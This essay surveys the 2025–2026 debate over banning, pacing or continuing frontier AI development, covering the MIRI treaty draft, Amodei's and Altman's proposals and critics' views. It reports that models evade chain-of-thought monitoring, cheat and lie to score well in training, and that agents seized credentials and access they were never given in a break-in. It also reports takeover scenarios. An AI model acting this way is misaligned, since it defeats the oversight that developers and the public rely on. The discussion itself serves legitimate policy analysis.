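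In the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), four MIRI researchers respond to AI companies' plan to automate alignment research. They argue that AI strong enough to solve the hard problems may already be dangerous. The plan therefore needs systems that are both capable enough to help and safe enough to use, and nobody has shown whether such systems will exist. It also depends on noticing failures, which OpenAI was slow to do with its own agents.

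### The missing probability

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon, but they show no calculation. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* is the title of Kraus's (2025) review of the book, and it is difficult to derive a precise probability from unsettled questions. If someone gives each of the three premises an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51%. To reach 90%, they would need to be about 97% sure of each, which is a lot of confidence about a kind of system nobody has built.

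Scher and colleagues argue that the exact figure doesn't matter much, because even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. This is a good reason to act, but it doesn't establish that the right action is a ban. If the chance of extinction were 90%, almost any measure that substantially lowered it would be justified, but at 10% the choice between a ban and a slowdown depends on how much further a ban would lower the risk and what people would lose by waiting.

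### The Statement on Superintelligence

The most widely signed call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, released on October 22, 2025. Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result, and the public strongly supports it. The statement does not rely on a probability.

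The statement has gathered more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first to sign, along with five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Such a broad coalition probably agrees on little beyond the statement itself. The accompanying text mentions unemployment, lost freedoms and national security as well as extinction, so signing the statement does not mean endorsing MIRI's argument.

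In March 2023 the same institute had called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A pause with an end date expires unless somebody extends it, whereas the prohibition in the Statement continues until both conditions hold, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to build superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Companies similarly cannot sell a new drug until they have shown that it is safe, but drug regulators have agreed on what counts as proof, and nobody has done so for superintelligence.

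On the second condition, the institute published a poll of Americans in which 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show this, because someone could want both regulation and a race.

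### What a ban would cover

A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before one exists, so it has to restrict something that inspectors can measure earlier. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on computing power, drawing on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft is much more detailed.

It measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low enough to ban training new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.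 The United States and China would lead the coalition, and Scher and colleagues want it to extend to every country, because an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, which is the part most likely to alarm scientists. The restriction is there because better algorithms let smaller runs achieve the same results. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about 4.2 years, runs of just under 10²² FLOP, too small to need approval, would match what runs at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP achieve now.

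The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, and it exempts AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars. The institute behind the Statement also wants to keep tools that solve particular problems in health, energy and education. Either proposal would allow a program that reads X-rays. A general system that might discover new medicines would be a harder case, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up some beneficial capabilities.

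They wanted the halt before AI could automate much of AI research, since systems that can do this might find ways around limits on hardware. Anthropic now says that Claude leads about a quarter of its research and development work, so there may be little time left. The draft's reasoning implies that governments would have to control how people run AI, as well as how they train it, once such systems exist.

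In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on September 23, 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve companies that broke the law. The bill's definition of superintelligence may cause trouble because, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), a summary of the bill includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to most definitions of AGI. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

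MIRI's more modest immediate priority is for governments to build an "off switch", meaning the ability to find and shut down frontier projects if they decide to. People can support this without wanting a ban now. For example, Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) strongly supports the off switch but expresses doubts about a long halt.

### Whether a ban would end

Critics worry that a temporary ban would become permanent. Neither the Statement nor the draft treaty has an end date, and MIRI says that aligning superintelligence could take several generations of researchers. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully.

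MIRI's argument makes these conditions hard to meet. If only a real superintelligence can test a method for aligning one, researchers cannot collect decisive evidence while the ban lasts. They could show that a method works on weaker systems, but MIRI considers that kind of evidence inadequate when AI companies offer it. MIRI hopes for a theory that could predict from a system's training how it would behave once it had power, but says that such a theory would get only one real test. Lifting the ban would therefore always be risky, though it might be far less so after decades of unhurried work.

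The best reply is that governments can shorten a ban that proves too long, whereas extinction is permanent. Scher and colleagues say that even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. This argument works only if the people in charge of a ban would be willing to give it up. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the current course is worse because it could leave ten people or fewer in control of a superintelligence.

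### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive unlikely, and that he had not seen the company compromise on safety. He feared that competition would eventually force it to. Coxon urged other researchers to "call for different conditions". He wrote, in a passage quoted by NDTV, that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Such a ban would cover more than a ban on superintelligence.

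Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Two safety researchers at Google DeepMind then announced their departures. Bilal Chughtai wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all", but was optimistic that people could avoid this. He asked for coordination "to avoid this manic race between AI companies", according to Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*. Josh Engels, who had left three weeks earlier to join METR, wrote "I think we need more time", and explained that this meant pacing development so capabilities did not outrun alignment, according to The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026).

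News reports often group these researchers with Alex Turner, who announced in July that he was leaving DeepMind over Google's contract with the Pentagon. He said the contract lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He also told NDTV, in *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), that he wants OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own and thinks the United States and China will have to coordinate.

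The departures are good evidence that some people close to the work do not believe their employers can control the systems they are trying to build. They are weaker evidence for a ban, because Chughtai and Engels asked for coordination and a slower pace. Some of the clearest support for a ban comes from people who still work at the companies. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders bill and called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

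## The case for slowing down

Most of the company leaders and researchers who called for a slower pace in 2026 want AI development to continue. They argue that AI capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to understand AI systems, secure them and govern their use. If companies improved capabilities more slowly, this work could catch up, and most of the benefits of AI would still arrive, only later.

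The case for slowing down needs weaker premises than the case for a ban, which assumes that superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Supporters of a slowdown need only believe that the danger grows with the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can check, and that people would use extra time to narrow that gap. The second premise is more doubtful. If safety researchers learned little in the extra time, or if MIRI is right that nobody can test the important methods on weaker systems, a slower pace would mostly postpone the danger.

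### When better models weaken a safeguard

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes a safeguard that has become less useful as models have improved. Current models reason in writing before they answer, and OpenAI monitors this reasoning, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. During training, the company rewards results and does not reward or penalize the reasoning, so a model gains nothing directly by hiding what it is doing.

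Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

All three changes come from making models more capable or giving them more complex work. OpenAI could therefore lose track of what its models are doing even if its safety staff worked as hard as before. Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so not every protection is falling behind. But if monitoring keeps getting worse, both OpenAI and outsiders will find such claims harder to check.

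Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, argued in lectures in November that current training methods produce models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He thinks that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even.

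### The first calls, in 2022 and 2023

In December 2022 Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' 2023 survey, published an essay called *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She asked people who already worried about AI to take a slowdown seriously, since many of them assumed it was impossible and worked only on making AI safe. Grace argued that societies have held back other valuable technologies, including nuclear power and genetically modified food. She also doubted that AI was a normal arms race, because a country gains nothing by being the first to build a system that nobody can control.

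Three months later, the Future of Life Institute made a more definite proposal in a letter calling for a six-month pause. It asked all AI laboratories to pause publicly and verifiably, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Elon Musk signed the letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not, and no leading laboratory paused.

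Anthropic's chief executive still thinks the letter was a mistake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said how to use the time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment, he says, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

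This is a reasonable objection to a pause for alignment research, but it is much weaker against the rest of the letter. Writing safety rules, training auditors and setting up a regulator all take time, and none of them requires a model that can deceive people. Amodei now wants most of these things himself. If governments had started on them in 2023, companies might have had less to improvise in 2026.

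### Requests from inside the industry

In June 2026, Favaro and Clark asked for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that their condition for any pause was that several well-resourced laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, stop on the same terms. According to Scientific American, Anthropic loosely modeled the idea on the agreements covering intermediate-range nuclear missiles. A Council on Foreign Relations article called Anthropic's warning absolutely right but said the company had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

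In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of competing companies asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei, Clark and Pachocki signed, as did the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

The signatories said that society "may need the option to buy time" and that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. This modest wording probably helped attract so many senior signatories, but it also makes their signatures weak evidence of support for a slowdown.

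*Pacing* also differs from slowing down in the ordinary sense. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes an analogy by the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, in which pausing means stepping on a car's brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour. Mowshowitz thinks most signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as their opponents want it to, because those opponents don't expect such a large acceleration. If he is right, much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress by default, and the two sides might accept a similar speed.

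Pachocki went further in his September post, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He also wants these standards to become compulsory, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and asks governments to make international coordination a top priority.

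Later that month, he joined Hinton, Bengio, Clark and others in a paper addressed to governments. It has more than 20 authors, according to the Romanian news site HotNews.ro's article *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. They warn that an intelligence explosion could compress years of AI progress into months or less, and that governments may no longer have time to act once one begins.

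One concern behind calls for a slowdown is that capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt, for example to cyberattacks on essential infrastructure. Another is that people could lose oversight of automated research. A third is that a small lead could become a decisive advantage for one company or state, and even the prospect of this could start an international conflict. This third concern gives people who don't fear rogue AI a reason to support a slowdown, because a company could use perfectly obedient systems to escape every check on its power.

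A Greek report on the same paper, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), gives more detail on the remedies. The researchers want auditors inside companies and compulsory reports on how much research AI does, how fast it is progressing, how companies divide their research spending and when they use AI for important research decisions. They also propose limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and monitoring of risky experiments, with the power to halt them.

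The authors signed in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, whose chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, also signed. They concede that hardware shortages, diminishing returns or the difficulty of automating the last parts of research could prevent an intelligence explosion. Their case for preparing early remains fairly strong despite this uncertainty, because reports and auditors cost little if they turn out to be unnecessary. A binding limit on growth is harder to justify on the same evidence.

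### Amodei's September essay

On September 12, 2026, Amodei wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI models, although progress would still seem fast.

The first argument is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The best outside check on this claim came in November, when METR examined Anthropic's internal data. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

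METR calls the 80% a guess, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* adds that METR used Anthropic's private measure of capability rather than the public one. It also summarises technologist Ramez Naam's argument that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating yet. So Amodei's first reason has some support from outside his company, but nobody can check it without Anthropic's unpublished data.

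His second reason is the break-in at Hugging Face. He says that a swarm of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei doesn't show how he arrived at either figure. The scenario also assumes that capabilities improve while alignment stays the same, which Pachocki's report on Astra gives some reason to doubt. But a developer would need good evidence of better alignment before relying on it. Amodei has better support for saying that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since Anthropic and others have had similar, less severe ones.

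He proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so they can check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its safety promises. Bank supervisors already work inside some banks in this way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei says that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the third step, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it does not overtake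 the United States during a slowdown.

He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would use the time to improve their operations and alignment methods, study what happens inside models, and test them for longer. In his view, researchers now have models worth studying, which they did not have in 2023.

The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Dario Amodei within a day, according to Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. But Altman promised only to match the first step, and Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan.

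### Five principles for legislation

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes American legislation. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise.

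Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that the first reason applies only to a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant developer took part. He also finds that Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if it could not. This is a serious gap, because the choice between slowing and stopping depends largely on that belief.

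Some of the five principles would affect the pace of AI progress much more than others. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, has the fullest account of the first two, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises all five.

| Principle | What companies would have to do | How it could slow them |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess a frontier model before training it or using it internally; disclose serious incidents; share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators | Slightly, by the time an assessment takes |
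| Testing and auditing | Let agencies or licensed testers look for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control | Government could block release, internal use or training |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access like an employee's | Not directly, but evaluators could detect breaches of the other rules |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successors | Each new frontier model would bring a delay |
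| Pacing the frontier | Meet compulsory safety thresholds before advancing further | Progress would stop at a threshold until the company met it |

The first two principles cover training and internal use as well as public release, so they could reach internal testing like OpenAI's.

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that American states can exceed. Companies that follow them would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but worries that companies could meet the first principle with paperwork alone. He says Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another that it actually uses. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI give their embedded evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

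Representative Casar, who wants a ban, considers the whole approach too weak because it would still allow developers to build something uncontrollable after a 90-day wait.

### How a waiting period would slow self-improvement

The fourth principle, the most original part of the proposal, is a waiting period before a new model that advances the frontier can be used in research on later models. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running away. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei's proposed law would require 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

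When a company finishes a stronger model today, it can immediately use it to help develop the next one, so each improvement can speed up the one after it. Under the rule, the company would have to continue that work with its older model until the wait was over. Meanwhile, evaluators could test the new model, and safety researchers could use it.

A simple calculation shows how much time this would cost. Suppose that building the next model takes *R* days with the old model's help, that the new model makes research *s* times as fast, and that the wait lasts *W* days, with *W* shorter than *R*. Without the rule, the work takes *R*/*s* days. With it, the company works at the old speed for *W* days and does the rest at the new speed. The time lost is

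$$\left(W+\frac{R-W}{s}\right)-\frac{R}{s}=W\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

If *R* is 180 days and the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays the next model by 45 days, from day 90 to day 135. If the new model speeds up research by only 10%, the same wait causes a delay of about 8 days. The rule would therefore delay a company little unless AI was doing much of its research, which is when Amodei thinks a limit is necessary. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay the next model by only a week even if the new model doubled the speed of research.

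The effect grows over several generations. If each model doubled the speed of research, the next three would take about 158 days without the rule and 270 with it. In this simplified picture, an unlimited number of generations would fit into 180 days without the rule. The 90-day wait would prevent this, because the models doing the research on any given day would be at least 90 days old.

Progress could still become very fast. By the third of those generations, the company would finish a new model before it had permission to use the previous one, and unexamined models would begin to pile up. An agency would then probably have to extend the wait, and much would depend on whether it had the staff and independence to do so. The calculation also leaves out limits on computing power and the time that large training runs take, both of which would slow progress with or without the rule.

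Lawmakers would have trouble with the exemption for safety work. Pachocki writes that concrete progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to general progress; training on human feedback, for example, was key to making early AI assistants. A company could honestly describe a lot of research as safety work and still end up with a more capable successor model. Evaluators inside the company might catch obvious abuses, but borderline cases would be common.

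The law would also need to define "new frontier model". If the definition depended on the size of each improvement, a company might make many small ones to avoid the wait. Measuring improvement against the last model that had completed its wait would help prevent this.

Amodei says that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 60 to 90 days on its own could therefore lose most of its lead, which is why he wants Congress to impose the wait on everyone.

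### Altman's limit on superintelligence

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Like Amodei, they want to keep building more capable AI. They agree with him that companies should have to show adequate safeguards before passing certain levels of capability, and that shared standards should protect cautious companies from careless competitors.

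The main difference between them is that Amodei would limit how fast AI can improve itself, while Altman would limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under Amodei's limit alone, AI could eventually reach any level, provided that companies took the required time over each step. Under Altman's alone, companies could reach the ceiling as quickly as they liked but would have to stay there until people agreed to raise it.

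Altman's ceiling would apply even to perfectly aligned AI. He and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it had good intentions. Amodei's case for pacing depends much more on the need to make models safe, so solving alignment would remove most of his reasons for going slowly but only some of Altman's.

Amodei's proposal is also far more definite. Altman and Brockman don't say how high the ceiling should be or who would enforce it. They do suggest a measure, perplexity, which they call their closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th of *N* words, then

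$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower scores.

Perplexity is a useful measure of initial training, but it can miss improvements that developers make afterwards. Two models could have the same perplexity even if only one could carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests for reasons like this, and wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models.

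Altman was never wholly opposed to limits. In May 2023 he, Brockman and a colleague wrote that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capabilities. The same year, he and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Both positions concerned a future danger, and OpenAI kept building larger models.

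OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow as recursive self-improvement approached. In June 2026, days after Anthropic's post, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder.

In September, Sam Altman began to support slowing down now. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reports that he told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly with other laboratories. Days later he publicly agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier". In a November post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, he wrote that a limit on superintelligence was "not a natural position for me to be excited about" because he loves technological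 acceleration.

### Slowing now or being able to slow later

These people disagree about whether a slowdown should begin now, though news reports often treat them as one movement. Amodei has wanted slower improvement since September. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now to give themselves time to build the security, governance and risk management they need to have the option to slow down sharply later, when it matters most.

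Favaro and Clark, by contrast, asked for an option the world might use later. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for the same, though some of its signatories want more. In a personal comment published with the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman of Thinking Machines says he signed because coordination might become necessary, and would like companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves. The September paper also leans towards preparation, but it calls for governments to be ready before an explosion begins, which may leave them very little time.

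Pachocki is in between. He says that no laboratory could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer, but he does not say that OpenAI was already going too fast when he wrote.

People who want only the option to slow down can avoid deciding whether today's models are dangerous enough to justify a delay. But the tools for slowing down take time to build, and nobody knows how much time is left. If Anthropic is right that AI could soon take over much more of its research, the tools may arrive too late unless development slows before they are ready. Slowing now makes this less likely, but it also delays AI's benefits on evidence that may turn out to be wrong.

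### Releasing stronger models while calling for a slowdown

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his September essay. On November 9, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models yet, though only vetted organisations received Mythos. OpenAI's behaviour also fit poorly with calls to slow down. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the day Pachocki called for slowdowns, the company said its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company's count began in January 2025.

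Critics argue that AI executives who voice these fears should act on them. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically suggests that Altman is in a position to address his own concern. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argued that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic.

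Anthropic responds that it never promised to stop. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting model training. But a company that doesn't say how fast is too fast can describe almost any series of releases as pacing. The 14-day wait is better in this respect because evaluators inside the company could check whether Anthropic keeps to it.

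Both companies also point to their competitors. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he does not think the field should collectively accelerate such research greatly. A company can consistently favour a slower pace for the whole field while keeping up with its rivals. But it could use the same reasoning to excuse any pace, however dangerous, as long as one rival kept going. Both companies have nonetheless delayed some training on their own.

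Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. People will need capable, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents, and those models may have to be about as strong as the ones they defend against. He warns against using this argument as an excuse for recklessness. The need for defence is a better reason to give strong models to defenders than to use them to build stronger ones.

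Amodei also argues that Anthropic can influence other companies to improve their safety practices, partly because talented people choose to work where the practices are good. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that a company at the front also accelerates the whole field.

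Amodei also concedes in a footnote that the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to hold back, since it could keep much of its influence without pushing the frontier forward. To answer him, Amodei would have to show that the benefit of the extra influence from being first outweighs the harm from the extra speed, and neither essay contains an estimate of either effect.

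## The case for keeping the current course

People who see no need to change the overall pace of AI development often have different reasons. Some think AI will change the world too slowly for the speed of research to matter much. Others doubt that the feared systems are close, or trust engineers and customers to keep AI safe. Still others think the debate about speed distracts from harm that AI already does. These arguments don't depend on each other, and the events of 2026 weakened some more than others.

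### A technology that spreads slowly

The most developed argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

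Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, such as large language models, making useful products, and adopting those products. Each step has its own speed limit. Electricity, for example, barely affected measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings, reorganise the work and train people differently before they gained much.

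AI takes longer to develop where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. AI systems also can't learn much of what organisations know by reading, because it isn't written down.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that both the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, and conclude that the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant" to its effects. If that is right, slowing frontier research would achieve little. Their view also doesn't require research progress to be slow. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. By the same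 reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 don't refute their view.

Narayanan's best evidence comes from software engineering, where AI has spread fastest. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, he says that AI now writes most code but the number of employed software engineers is still growing. Engineers also decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it, and these tasks have expanded to fill the time saved. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, suggested that new companies might organise themselves around AI and need much less human judgment. A few years of data from existing companies can't rule that out.

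AI research itself may be an exception to slow adoption, because AI companies build the tools, understand them and can use them the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement arrives. There has been no such moment, but by Anthropic's count the share of its research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, which is hard to call gradual. They would answer that even unlimited progress in methods cannot change the economy until it is turned into products and institutions adopt them.

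That answer works for the economy, but not for the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing, before anyone had adopted them. This one incident shows that some serious risk comes from development, though not that most of it does.

The break-in also bears on how Narayanan and Kapoor would keep advanced AI under control. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they say the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than from intelligence. They would keep AI systems from acquiring much power, whereas MIRI worries about what a powerful system would want. In the break-in, OpenAI's agents acquired credentials and access that nobody had meant to give them. Better security might have stopped them, so limiting AI systems' power could still work, but a leading company failed to do it with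 systems far weaker than those MIRI fears.

The essay predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion does not cover getting someone to give a small sum to charity, which people often do willingly. If AI clearly surpassed trained people at either task, the essay's claim that human performance is already near the limit in such areas would be wrong.

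### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan limited their argument about slow adoption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, two months before the break-in became public. They say an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore offers little protection against misuse, and their case on safety depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability.

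They want governments to help defenders by investing in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. AI would help find weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals, schools and power grids. Companies that sell synthetic biological material would screen orders better. These measures would work whichever company or country a dangerous model came from.

The history of the internet gives this approach some support. Early computer worms did billions of dollars in damage, and society responded with better browsers, faster software fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Automated tools for finding flaws have far outperformed unaided people for years and are free to download, yet defenders have benefited from them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping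 websites and search engines.

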